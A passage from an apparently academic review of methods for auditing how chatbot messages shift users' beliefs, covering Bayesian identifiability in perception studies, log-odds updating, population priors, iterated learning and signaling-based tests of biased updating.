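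Kovach and colleagues turned the patterns into four testable properties. Consistency means that average beliefs move towards the recommendation, if they move. Monotonicity means that people who start higher also end higher. Reactionary updating means that the more a recommendation contradicts someone's belief, the further they move. Threshold updating means that a recommendation has no effect when it confirms a strong enough belief. The pooled data are consistent with all four. In those data, "Over 21" had no effect on people who already gave being over 21 at least 62%, and "Under 21" had no effect on people who gave it at most 31%. Only 47% of individuals showed thresholds. At least 97% passed the tests of the other three properties, but those tests detect only significant violations, and someone who never changes an answer passes them.

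Three models of updating then competed to predict the data:

- An extended version of Grether's rule starts from the stated success rates and has a third parameter for a general lean towards one answer.
- The contraction rule moves everyone part of the way towards a fixed belief. After "Over 21", the fitted version is 70% of the prior plus 30% of 0.85.
- Weighted inertial updating treats the recommendation as a constraint. Someone who already gives "Over 21" at least 50% stays where they are, and anyone below that moves 56% of the way to 50%.

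Of the variation in the data that any model could predict, Grether's rule captured 42%. The contraction rule captured 91% with four parameters, and inertial updating captured the same share with one. A version of inertial updating in which people set their own thresholds captured 95%. Grether's rule does badly because it multiplies odds, so it allows only small moves from beliefs near 0 or 100%, where people moved most.

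Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped to develop weighted inertial updating, which is a reason to want an independent replication, although its lead over Grether's rule held up on data that the researchers hadn't used to fit the models. When they compared the models person by person, Grether's rule still predicted 38% of participants better than the flexible inertial version did. Participants also left 78.6% of answers unchanged, much as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, so a model that lets people keep their answers has an advantage from the start.

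Kovach and colleagues also argue that Bayes' rule can't explain why people moved away from 0 and 100%. That argument depends on people who answered 0 or 100% meaning it literally. The researchers tested this assumption by applying Grether's rule with less extreme beliefs behind those answers, and the rule still came last.

If the inertial model is right about most people, asking them for a likelihood ratio means asking for a number they don't use. They seem to read "More likely Over 21" as a reason to be at least somewhat sure of it, so people who are already that sure have nothing to change. But participants gave the assistant's recommendation about 3 points more weight for every 10 points more accurate they thought it was.

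### Why free conversation is harder

An urn yields a few colours and the age assistant had two possible messages, but a chatbot can reply with any of an enormous number of texts, and each reply depends on what the user wrote last. Even if an auditor sorted every reply into two kinds, a ten-turn conversation could take 1,024 paths, and a full set of likelihoods would need two probabilities for each. Asking a person for 2,048 probabilities is impractical, and few people could give even the first ten with any confidence. Using fewer categories makes the task manageable, but the auditor's choice of categories then partly determines the ratio, as it did in the trial of twelve people.

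Nobody can tell users the information structure without knowing it. A developer can calculate how probable a particular reply was, given the model and the prompt. But the likelihood ratio compares that with the reply's probability if the supplement didn't work. In that world, researchers would have published different studies and the model would have trained on different text, so the developer would also have to guess that probability. Users would also have little reason to rely on the developer's ratio. In the last row of the urn table, the alternative theory made a red ball more than ten times as probable as the stated structure did, and the ratio fell from 4 to 1.12. Any particular reply of several hundred words is extremely improbable under the stated structure, so a user's alternative theory could easily make it many times more probable, and the stated ratio would then have little effect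 on that user's conclusion.

Forecasts work better, because a user can predict where their belief will end up without imagining what the chatbot will say. Someone about to ask about a supplement could plausibly say they expect their belief to end up between 20% and 70%. They could not make such a forecast about subjects the chatbot raises on its own, since they don't know these will come up. If their belief ends up at 70%, the auditor still has to work out whether the chatbot would ever have moved it to 20%.

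## Separating prior from likelihood by varying the evidence

A researcher can vary the evidence and see how people's answers change, instead of asking them how they read a message. A single answer depends on both the person's starting belief and the weight they gave the evidence, but comparing answers to stronger and weaker evidence can sometimes separate the two. Vision scientists have studied in the most detail when this works, because people can't describe how much weight their visual system gives to a glimpse.

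### Why one glimpse is not enough

In a typical experiment, someone sees a tilted bar for a fraction of a second, then turns a knob to match its tilt. Bayesian models of perception explain the answer with a prior, which describes the tilts the person expects, a likelihood, which describes how probable the visual signal is for each tilt, and a loss function, which describes how bad each error is. In these models, the person gives the answer with the lowest expected loss.

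In 2014, Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, pointed out that these components affect the answer only through their product. For each possible answer, the person adds up

likelihood × prior × cost of that answer

over all the tilts the bar might have. If a researcher multiplies the components by three factors that vary with the tilt but always have the same product, the best answer stays the same. For example, someone might expect near-vertical bars twice as strongly but care half as much about mistakes when the bar is near-vertical. All their answers would be the same as before.

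Acerbi and colleagues list three kinds of information that can remove the ambiguity: a theory of sensory noise that restricts the likelihood, a reward scheme that sets the penalty for errors, and measurements from other conditions or experiments. They also show how to check a design before using it, by simulating a typical participant and working out which other combinations of components would produce nearly the same answers.

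### Recovering the components from many answers

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, work out when researchers can recover all three components from behaviour. In their model, a bar with tilt θ produces an internal signal

m = F(θ) + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Where F is steep, a small change in tilt changes the signal a lot, so the person sees tilt precisely. The measure of precision is the Fisher information

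J(θ) = (slope of F at θ)² / σ²

and the person's reading of the tilt has a standard deviation of about 1/√J.

Precision is the easiest component to recover, because it determines how much a person's answers to the same bar vary. Suppose those answers have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a researcher shows the person one bar at 40 degrees and another at 41 degrees, many times each. The person will give the larger answer to the second bar about 56% of the time. This percentage rises as the person sees more precisely, and Hahn and colleagues prove that the percentage determines J whatever the loss function is.

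The prior shows up in systematic errors. If the cost of an error is its square and the noise is small, then

average error = (1/J) × (slope of the log prior) + (slope of 1/J)

The first term pulls answers towards the tilts the person expects, and the pull is stronger when they see less clearly. The second term pushes answers towards tilts the person sees less precisely, and it is zero if precision is the same everywhere. If the standard deviation is 5 degrees everywhere, 1/J is 25, and a prior that rises by 2% per degree will shift answers by 25 × 0.02, or half a degree, on average. A researcher who knows J and the average errors can therefore calculate the slope of the log prior at every tilt, which gives the prior. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the prior's basic shape.

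This calculation assumes that the researcher knows the loss function. Suppose the researcher knows only that the cost is the size of the error raised to some power. An observer with power p₁ then gives the same answers as one with power p₂ and the same precision if their priors satisfy

prior 2 ∝ prior 1 × J^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

This holds when there is only one noise level and the noise is small. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical bars as for bars at 45 degrees, and the participant considers both equally likely and has a squared loss. Every row of the table then fits the participant's answers equally well.

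| Cost of an error | Prior for vertical, relative to 45 degrees |
|---|---|
| The same for every error | 0.35 |
| Second power | 1 |
| Fourth power | 2 |
| Eighth power | 8 |

A researcher who assumed the wrong row could conclude that someone strongly expects vertical bars when they have no such expectation. Hahn and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials at one noise level and could not identify the correct loss function from the quality of the fit. This problem does not arise when precision is uniform, because J then has no effect on the shape of the prior.

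### Why more noise levels help

Researchers can make perception noisier by showing the bar for less time or at lower contrast. Both terms in the formula for average error are proportional to σ², so two observers who match under the formula at one noise level match under it at every level. But the formula omits smaller terms that grow faster than σ², and the observers usually differ in those. Almost any loss function can explain the total error at one noise level, given a suitable prior. Measuring at a second level also shows how the error grows with noise, which most of the wrong loss functions predict incorrectly.

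Hahn and colleagues prove that two small noise levels are enough to identify nearly all combinations of prior, precision and loss, given enough trials. The researcher doesn't need to know how noisy each condition is, only that the noise levels differ. Random slips in turning the knob don't affect the result. In simulations, going from one noise level to four sometimes helped more than doubling the number of trials did, and even 40,000 trials at one level weren't always enough to identify the loss function.

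In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) give an intuitive reason why varying the noise in the evidence helps separate a person's prior from their cost function. Noisier evidence gives the prior more influence on what the person believes, while the cost function affects only how they act on that belief. For example, someone who keeps falling short of a target may expect targets to be close or may be saving effort. In a simulated task, 45 trials at each of two noise levels separated these explanations better than 90 trials at either level alone.

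Hahn and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. With 2,000 trials from one duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, so the data barely distinguished them. With 2,000 trials from two very different durations, the gap could exceed 20. The full set of 9,936 trials favoured a loss function with a high exponent, such as 8, over the squared error that researchers often assume. It also favoured a nearly flat prior, which matches the tilts shown in the experiment.

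A second dataset, in which people reproduced time intervals, shows where the method fails. Researchers usually model this task with noise that grows in proportion to the interval and a prior that is normal on a logarithmic scale. If the prior has standard deviation s on that scale, someone who reports the mean of their posterior gives the same answers as someone who reports its median but has a prior centred e^(s²/2) times higher, which is 2% higher when s is 0.2. This holds at every noise level, because noise changes the effects of the prior and the reporting rule by the same factor.

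As expected, very different loss functions fitted the interval data almost equally well, and simulating four noise levels didn't help tell them apart. In simulation, training participants on intervals that clustered around two lengths did help, because it changed their prior. Hahn and colleagues prove that exceptions like this have zero probability for a randomly drawn prior and precision. The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, since the exception here is a standard model in the field.

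### When the stimulus is an argument

Several of these assumptions fail when someone reads an argument instead of looking at a tilted bar. Tilt is a single continuous quantity, whereas a claim is either true or false and arguments differ in many ways. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover discrete or high-dimensional variables.

Repeating the evidence also works less well for arguments than for perception. A participant can see the same bar hundreds of times, and the variation in their answers shows how precisely they see it. Someone who reads the same argument twice remembers it, so their second answer shows little about how uncertain their reading was. The first reading may also have changed their belief, so they no longer have the same prior.

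A deeper problem is that Hahn and colleagues assume the loss from an error depends only on its size, not on which tilt is correct. If the loss also depends on the truth, the ambiguity that Acerbi and colleagues described returns at every noise level. The factor that raises the prior and lowers the loss doesn't involve the evidence, so changing the evidence can't reveal it. People do have stakes in whether claims are true, like the insomniac who must pay for a clinic if the supplement fails. An auditor who can get honest probabilities avoids this problem, because they don't need to infer beliefs from responses that also depend on the loss.

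Finally, the theorems describe how to recover the components of a person's model if the person follows Bayes' rule, but they don't establish that the person does. Hahn and colleagues suggest simulating the fitted model to see whether it reproduces the errors and variability in the real data. This could expose a bad model, but many of the violations of Bayes' rule that an auditor cares about would look like an unusual prior or likelihood.

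The strategy of keeping the prior fixed and changing the strength of the evidence does carry over, and it doesn't require knowing exactly how strong the evidence is.

### Adding evidence in log-odds

For a true-or-false claim, taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into addition:

log of posterior odds = log of prior odds + weight of the message

A message's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In natural log odds, 30% is −0.847 and 70% is 0.847, so a message that moves someone from 30% to 70% has a weight of about 1.69.

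Suppose an auditor sees only posteriors. Two users each ask a chatbot about two supplements, which each user initially considers equally likely to work. The chatbot cites a trial for one supplement and quotes a customer review for the other. User A ends up 70% confident that the first supplement works and 40% confident in the second, while user B ends up at 50% and 22%. Every row below reproduces all four numbers.

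| A's prior | B's prior | Likelihood ratio of the trial | Likelihood ratio of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 16% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 56% | 36% | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The auditor can add any constant to everyone's prior log-odds and subtract it from every weight, so even the direction of the evidence is undetermined. The review favours the supplement in the first two rows and counts against it in the third. But the difference between the two weights is the same in every row, so the trial's likelihood ratio is always 3.5 times the review's.

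An auditor could use that difference to check for influence by giving users the same facts about comparable supplements, once in plain language and once with flattery, and comparing the posteriors. If flattery makes a reply weigh more, the auditor learns this without knowing anyone's prior. The comparison can't prove that the extra weight is unjustified, because a user might think that chatbots are more enthusiastic about products that work. But the auditor could then ask the user specifically about the extra weight.

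### Fixing the constant

One measured prior is enough to fix the constant for everyone. If A reports a prior of 30%, only the second row remains, so B's prior must be about 16%. But an error in that one measurement affects every other estimate. If A mistakenly reports 25%, the calculated ratios become 7 for the trial and 2 for the review, both 29% too high. Measuring several people's priors reduces this risk and shows whether their answers are consistent with one another.

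An auditor can also measure the prior with a message that everyone knows to be empty, because its weight is zero and the posterior after it equals the prior. But people may not treat empty messages as empty. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) uses signals of which a quarter carry no information, and it includes a test, planned in advance, of whether people count these as support for what they already believe. Someone who did so would move away from 50% after an empty message, and an auditor would mistake the result for their prior.

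A third option is to use a source that is equally reliable whether or not the claim is true. Its favourable and unfavourable messages have equal and opposite weights, so the prior log-odds are the average of the log-odds after each. Suppose the source is right about 84% of the time whether or not a supplement works. Someone who starts at 30% goes to 70% after a favourable message and to 7% after an unfavourable one. Averaging the log-odds of 70% and 7% gives 30% again. The auditor doesn't need to know the 84% figure, but the person must believe that the source is equally reliable in both cases.

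### Testing the additive model

With one person, the additive model fits any posteriors, because the auditor can choose the weights to match. With several people and several messages, it makes predictions if each message has the same weight for everyone. In the example, once the auditor knows three of the four posteriors, the model determines the fourth. With 50 people and 6 messages, there are 300 posteriors but only 55 free quantities: 50 priors plus 6 weights, minus one because a constant can be shifted between the priors and the weights. The model predicts the other 245 posteriors, and those predictions could be wrong.

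But there are good reasons for a message to weigh differently for different people:

- They may trust the source to different degrees, and Noor and Yang show how distrust lowers a message's weight.
- One person may have already read the trial that the chatbot cites, so the citation tells them nothing new.
- They may disagree about the chatbot's motives, in which case praise can raise one person's belief and lower another's.

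The weights must also be additive, which requires each message to provide separate evidence. If a chatbot cites a trial and then a news article about the same trial, the article should add little, even if it might have been persuasive by itself. An auditor who found that the model failed would have to rule out all these explanations before blaming the users' reasoning or the chatbot.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the influence was legitimate. The design recovers how much weight people gave a message, but not how much it deserved, so flattery that raised everyone's log-odds equally would also pass. An auditor could let the weights differ between people, for example by assuming that people with similar priors read messages similarly, but this approach depends on how good a proxy one person's beliefs are for another's.

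### A message about the person's own median

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) constructs empty messages about subjects on which people already have opinions, such as crime, immigration and climate change. Participants first give their median for a number, the value they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. A source then tells them either that the answer is above their median or that it is below. The source either always tells the truth or always states the opposite, and participants judge how likely it is to be truthful.

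Someone who follows Bayes' rule should learn nothing about the source from this message. Let t be the probability they first gave the source being truthful. A truthful source says "above" if the answer is above the median, which has a probability of one half. A lying source says "above" if the answer is below the median, which also has a probability of one half. So the probability that the source is truthful, after hearing "above", is

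(t × ½) / (t × ½ + (1 − t) × ½) = t

The researcher needs to know the median of the person's prior but not the rest of it, however confident or uncertain the person is. The result also holds for people who underreact or overreact to evidence in general, because the message has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, and zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

Participants' trust did change, and they rated news that suited their political party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than news that didn't. Thaler interprets this as motivated reasoning. If their trust started at 50%, they updated as though welcome news had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of the source being truthful and unwelcome news had the same ratio against it.

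The design depends on people reporting their median accurately. Suppose someone reports a median but thinks the answer has a 54.5% chance of being on the side their party would like. They would then have good reason to trust a welcome message more than an unwelcome one, and if they began at 50% trust, Bayes' rule would produce the same 9-point gap. So a consistent error of less than 5 percentage points in where people place their median could produce the whole effect.

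An auditor could use the design with a chatbot. Before the conversation, a user might say that the supplement is equally likely to add more or less than 10 minutes of sleep. The chatbot then states that the answer is above 10 minutes. If users trust the chatbot more after it gives the answer they hoped for, something other than evidence is affecting their trust. However, this tests how users judge the source, not whether an ordinary conversation moved their belief too far. It also needs a claim about a quantity, and users must understand that the chatbot may be telling the truth or lying.

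### Inferring the size of an update from choices

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, avoid asking people for posteriors. They assume that a biased person's belief lies between their prior and the belief Bayes' rule prescribes:

belief = b × prior + (1 − b) × Bayesian posterior

Someone with b = 0 follows Bayes' rule, and someone with b = 1 never changes their mind. The researcher designs messages so that the person's choice reveals whether b is above or below some threshold.

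In the introductory example, a bag holds a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is the fair coin falls from 50% to 36%. They can now pay $1 to flip it again and win $1.40 if it lands heads. At 36%, accepting earns about 6 cents on average, so a risk-neutral person who declines must still think the fair coin is at least 46% likely. In the formula, this means b is at least 0.75.

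The same method works for supplements. Suppose 30% of supplements work, users know this, and they buy a supplement if they think it is at least 50% likely to work. To test whether b is above or below one half, the researcher needs a message that would take a Bayesian from 30% to 70%, because a user with b = ½ would move halfway, to 50%. The researcher always sends this message when the supplement works, and sends it 18% of the time when it doesn't. A user who then buys has moved at least half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a user who doesn't buy has moved less than half as far.

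The other message reveals that the supplement doesn't work, so nobody buys and the researcher learns nothing about b. The researcher repeats the procedure with new supplements until the useful message arrives. If m is the prior, c is the belief at which people buy, and t is the threshold for b, the expected number of rounds is

(c − m) / (m × (1 − t)) + 1

which is 0.2/0.15 + 1, or about 2.3, in this case. Seven rounds are enough for at least a 95% chance of an answer. To estimate b more precisely, the researcher can test a new threshold each time, halving the range of possible values. There is a limit, because a user with b above about 0.71 wouldn't buy even if the message proved that the supplement worked. No test based on this purchase can separate one such user from another.

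Chen and colleagues extend this to any finite number of states and actions. They prove that adapting the messages to earlier choices doesn't help, so the researcher can use the same set of messages throughout. They also show that each message can take the form of a recommended action. The best set of messages solves a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. The program maximizes the probability of a useful recommendation, meaning one that leaves a person with b exactly at the threshold undecided between the recommended action and what they would have done without a message. If that probability is p*, the expected number of rounds is 1/p*. One round is enough when every message can be useful, and the test is impossible when none can.

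Their model describes people who update too little, but checks on influence more often need to detect people who update too much. The same arithmetic covers this case if b is negative. A message with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 should move a Bayesian from 30% to 43%. A user who buys after receiving it has reached at least 50%, and so has moved at least one and a half times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

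The method still requires a prior, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the researcher knows both the person's prior and how much they value each outcome. If the person's prior is wrong but known, the method still works. Chen and colleagues write that an unknown prior makes the problem much harder, and they conjecture that the test becomes impossible if the person's prior and preferences are both unknown. A mistake about the prior alone can mislead the researcher. Suppose the researcher thinks a user's prior is 30% when it is 40%, and the user moves only 30% of the way to the Bayesian posterior. The message that should take them to 78% leaves them at about 52%, so they buy, and the researcher wrongly concludes that they moved at least half as far as they should have.

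Someone who only wants to persuade people doesn't face this difficulty. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of bias to study a sender who repeatedly tries to get someone to act, such as an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. The sender sees only what the person does. A message that is slightly stronger than necessary reduces the sender's payoff only a little, but one that is too weak fails completely. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with strong messages and weakens them cautiously until one fails. Its total loss relative to a sender who knew the bias from the start grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

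When the person's prior and bias are both unknown, the sender still only needs to find one threshold, the weakest message that works. For example, one user might have a prior of 30% and move halfway to the Bayesian posterior, while another has a prior of about 16% and follows Bayes' rule exactly. Both buy the supplement if the likelihood ratio is at least 5.4, and not otherwise. A seller can treat them identically and lose nothing, but an auditor who sees only their purchases can't tell which of them is updating correctly.

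## Using population priors in place of individual ones

An auditor who doesn't know a user's prior can instead survey other people to estimate a population prior, which is a distribution of priors across a group. This avoids questioning the user, which could change how they behave in the conversation. A verifier can also fix the distribution before the system talks to anyone, as a guarantee given in advance requires. But the auditor is then checking the system against the group's priors, and the user's own prior may be very different.

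### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose 90% of people are sceptics, who think a supplement has a 20% chance of working, and 10% are believers, who think it has an 80% chance. A chatbot sends everyone a message with a likelihood ratio of 4. The simplest population prior is the average, 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Bayes' rule moves someone with that prior to 58%.

| Group | Share of people | Prior | Correct posterior | Prediction from the average prior |
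|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 90% | 20% | 50% | 58% |
| Believers | 10% | 80% | 94% | 58% |

The correct posteriors average 54%, so the prediction of 58% is only 4 points too high on average. But it is 8 points too high for every sceptic and about 36 points too low for every believer. A specification that required each user's posterior to be within five points of the prediction would fail all of them, although they all followed Bayes' rule. It would pass a sceptic whom flattery had moved from the correct 50% to 58%.

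The 4-point error is systematic. When a message favours a claim, people with higher priors have less room to rise, so sceptics gain 30 points and believers only 14. The average of the posteriors is therefore always lower than the posterior of the average. When a message counts against the claim, the error reverses. With a ratio of 1/4, the average prior predicts 8%, but the correct average is 10%. A crowd of perfect Bayesians with different priors will therefore seem to underreact to evidence in both directions. From the crowd's move from 26% to 54%, an auditor would infer a ratio of 3.4 instead of 4.

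Keeping the whole distribution removes this error. The auditor then correctly predicts that 90% of people will end at 50% and 10% at 94%. But the distribution doesn't show which group a particular user belongs to. Someone who ends at 94% may be a believer who read the message correctly, or a sceptic who treated it as though its likelihood ratio were 64.

### Combining a person's report with the group

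If the user has reported a prior, the auditor can combine the report with the survey. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The models that do it are hierarchical, because they estimate a distribution for the group and a value for each person within it. The simplest version treats each report as the person's real prior plus a random error. With the same sceptics and believers, and errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the calculation goes as follows:

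1. The auditor asks everyone for their prior. The reports average 26 points, with a variance of 424.
2. The auditor asks some people again, soon enough that their beliefs haven't changed. Their two answers differ only because of errors, so half the variance of the differences is the error variance, σ² = 100.
3. Subtracting the error variance gives the variance of people's real priors, τ² = 424 − 100 = 324.
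4. The weight on a person's own report is w = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 324/424, or 0.76.
5. The estimate of each person's prior is

estimated prior = w × report + (1 − w) × group average

A report of 20% becomes 21%, and a report of 80% becomes 67%. This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. If the reports contained no error, w would be 1 and the auditor would use them unchanged. As errors grow, w falls towards 0 and everyone's estimate approaches 26%. Averaging n answers from the same person divides σ² by n, which gives that person's reports more weight.

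Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but here it does so at the believers' expense.

| Group | Typical error of the raw report | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 10 points | 7.8 points |
| Believers | 10 points | 14.9 points |
| Everyone | 10 points | 8.7 points |

The formula works best when real priors follow a bell curve, but these form two clusters. A model with two clusters would do better. It would treat a report of 80% as almost certainly a believer's and leave it unchanged, while someone who reported 50% would be nine times as likely to be a sceptic as a believer. But the auditor has to know that the second cluster exists, and a survey of 20 people has a 12% chance of including no believers.

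Shrinkage corrects only random errors, so it would leave the pull towards 50% that Danz and colleagues found. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* describes a model that accounts for such distortions directly, through each person's calibration and expertise. In two experiments, its combined estimates were more accurate than the mean or the median. But the model is designed to find the right answer, and an auditor needs to know what people believe, including their mistakes.

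### Priors taken from real-world frequencies

Auditors could skip the survey if people's priors matched how often things happen. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) found that a group's predictions about some everyday quantities look as though they come from such priors. They had 350 undergraduates predict a total from a single number, such as the life span of a man who is now 39, or the final takings of a film that has made $10 million so far. Each student answered one question about each of five quantities.

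The researchers compared people's median answers with those of an ideal Bayesian whose prior was the real distribution, such as the takings of 5,302 films. This Bayesian assumes an equal chance of coming across a film at any point in its run, and answers with the posterior median. The shape of the prior determines the best kind of prediction. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve around 75 years, so the best prediction is about 75 for any young man and slightly more than his current age for a very old one. Most films make little and a few make a great deal, so the best prediction is about one and a half times the takings so far.

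The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for life spans, film takings and running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. But their predictions for the reigns of pharaohs were too high. When the researchers asked 35 other students for the typical length of a reign, the median answer was 30 years, and a prior based on that figure matched the predictions closely. An auditor who relied on historical records would have used the wrong prior and would have needed to ask people instead.

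Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no agreed real distribution for time spent on hold to a box office, so they fitted a prior to people's answers. The best-fitting prior made the probability of a total wait T proportional to 1/T^2.43. With that prior, callers should multiply the time they have already waited by 2^(1/2.43), or 1.33, so someone who has waited 3 minutes should predict 4. But the fit assumes that callers think they are equally likely to be asked at any moment of the wait. If they thought the question became more likely in proportion to the time elapsed, a prior proportional to 1/T^1.43, which makes long waits far more probable, would produce the same answers. A group's answers, like one person's, therefore can't determine both the prior and the likelihood.

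### A crowd that knows more than its members

Each student gave only one answer per quantity, so the match with real frequencies was a property of the group's answers taken together. In 2008, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a group can produce the same match even if each person in it knows very little. In their model, called MinK, each person remembers just a few examples, typically two. Someone who remembers people dying at 40, 80 and 84, and is asked how long a man of 50 will live, ignores the 40 and answers 80, the smaller of the other two. If no remembered example is large enough, the person adds a fixed percentage to the number in the question.

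When averaged over many people, these guesses fitted Griffiths and Tenenbaum's data more closely than the Bayesian model did. But hardly any of those people have the population's prior. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 will make a very different prediction about the man of 50 from someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89. An auditor who used the population prior could therefore be wrong about almost every individual, even though they would be right about the medians.

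### Recovering a prior by iterated learning

Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated answers from the same people. Psychologists have a procedure for this called iterated learning, in which each answer generates the next question. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that, under certain conditions, the distribution of answers converges to the prior, whatever the first question is.

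In the supplement example, a participant starts each round with a prior of 30% that a supplement works, and thinks a chatbot cites a trial 49% of the time if it does and 9% of the time if it doesn't. The researcher picks a starting answer, "works" or "doesn't work", and generates a message that cites a trial with the probability for that answer. The participant reads the message and answers "works" or "doesn't work" about a new supplement. That answer sets the probability of a citation in the next message, and so on. The participant samples each answer from the posterior rather than always choosing the more likely one, so someone who thinks there is a 70% chance the supplement works answers "works" 70% of the time.

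| Round | Chance of "works", starting from "works" | Chance of "works", starting from "doesn't work" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 24% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% |
| 3 | 31% | 30% |

Both chains approach 30% because of Bayes plausibility. Once 30% of answers are "works", messages arrive as often as the participant expects, so the posteriors average 30%, and on average 30% of the next answers are "works" too.

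Griffiths and Kalish assume that everyone in the chain learns and produces messages in the same way, that people sample their answers, and that the chain can't get stuck on one answer. The researcher must also generate messages with the probabilities the participants assume. If any assumption fails, the chain may settle somewhere other than the prior. If participants always chose the more likely answer, this chain would settle at 15%. If they sampled but the messages came from a seller's chatbot that cites a trial 45% of the time when the supplement doesn't work, the chain would settle at 43%. So a researcher can use iterated learning to recover a prior without asking for it, but only if they already know the likelihood.

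The chain can also pass from person to person. In *Iterated learning*, by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. By the eighth generation, the chains had settled on a rising straight line whatever the first person saw, even a random pattern. But such a chain can hide disagreement. If the chain passed between randomly chosen sceptics and believers, and the messages were 80% likely if the supplement worked and 20% likely if it didn't, the chain would settle at 26%, which is nobody's prior.

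Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, ran each chain within a single person. Each of their 35 participants made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. If someone predicted that a film would make $60 million, their next question about films used a random figure between zero and $60 million. Within four predictions, answers no longer depended on the starting figure.

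In this design, MinK predicts that once the figures in the questions fall below the smallest example a person remembers, the person will always give that example as their answer. Over the last ten predictions, participants instead gave larger answers to larger figures, on average, for all six quantities the researchers analysed. The distribution of their answers was also closer to the real one than MinK's predictions were for four of the six quantities. MinK did slightly better for poems and life spans.

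This is good evidence against people relying on two fixed memories, but weaker evidence that each person holds the population's prior. Ten settled answers per quantity are too few to reconstruct one person's distribution. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that someone who retrieved a few examples from a large store each time would be indistinguishable from their Bayesian learner. They also concede that the prior and the way people turn beliefs into answers can't be identified separately. For example, the supplement chain settles at 15% whether the prior is 15% and people sample their answers, or the prior is 30% and they always choose the more likely answer.

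### When the person's own data are uninformative

When one person's data can't determine a model's parameters, researchers sometimes hope that a population prior will make up for it. In 2016, the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed estimating the parameters of many people in one dataset, then using the distribution of those estimates as a prior for fitting new people. He reported more reliable estimates and better predictions.

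Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, tested whether empirical priors improve parameter estimates. They used simulations because they could check estimates only against known parameters. They based the simulations on data from 166 people who had chosen repeatedly between two options with different chances of a reward, and used the same four learning models as Gershman. Empirical priors didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the true parameters. A fully Bayesian version that also used the correlations between parameters wasn't reliable either when they tried it on models of risky choice. Small improvements to the experimental design clearly helped.

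They explain the problem with a simple model of memory. A word is either intact in memory, with probability I, or a person can reconstruct it, with probability R, so the chance of recalling it is

I + (1 − I) × R

If someone recalls 90% of words, the parameters might be I = 0.9 and R = 0, or I = 0 and R = 0.9. A prior that describes the usual range of each parameter separately doesn't determine which combination is correct. The population prior may also come from estimates that had the same ambiguity.

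For the check on influence, the corresponding parameters are the prior and the likelihood ratio. If an auditor knows only that a user ended at 70%, adding a population prior of 30% produces a likelihood ratio of 5.4. This ratio is not a measurement of the user alone, because one of its two inputs comes from other people. In the shrinkage formula, a person who reports nothing is equivalent to one whose report has infinite error, so w is zero and the estimate is the group average. Spektor and Kellen point out that partial pooling helps most when the design is informative and the model is identifiable but each person supplies little data.

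### Language models as predictors of people

Another way to replace an individual's answers is to have a language model predict them. Shen and colleagues tested part of this idea on their 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot. They gave four models the transcript, the statement the person had rated and the person's rating before the conversation, and asked them to predict the rating afterwards. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15–21% of the variation.

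The errors were typically 20–22 points on the 100-point scale, while the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done nearly as well. Some models were also biased, with Llama-3.1-70B overestimating the change by 2.8 points on average and GPT-4o underestimating it by 1.3. Frontier models have advanced considerably since those four and may now predict better.

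Adding the person's demographics and personality scores hardly helped. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. If profiles like these are so little help in predicting how someone will respond, dividing the population into demographic groups probably won't help an auditor much.

In this study, the statement being rated explained 23.1% of the variance in people's starting ratings. Even a perfect estimate of each statement's average rating would therefore leave about 77% of the variance unexplained. That remainder reflects how much individuals differ, although some of it comes from careless use of the slider. The study doesn't test whether a model can supply a prior, because the researchers gave the models each person's starting rating.

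A language model can learn to predict how flattery changes people's beliefs, and so can a Bayesian model fitted to logs of past conversations. Even accurate predictions therefore wouldn't show whether a belief change was justified.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to control how a simulated person updates their beliefs. They gave language models evidence from trials at London's Old Bailey and told them to update by a stated rule, such as Bayes' rule or Grether's. Large models could approximate the rules from instructions alone. Small models couldn't, but reinforcement learning reduced their errors by 26.5% on versions of the rules they hadn't trained on. Persuaders trained against a variety of these simulated listeners changed beliefs 2.5–12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian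 ones.

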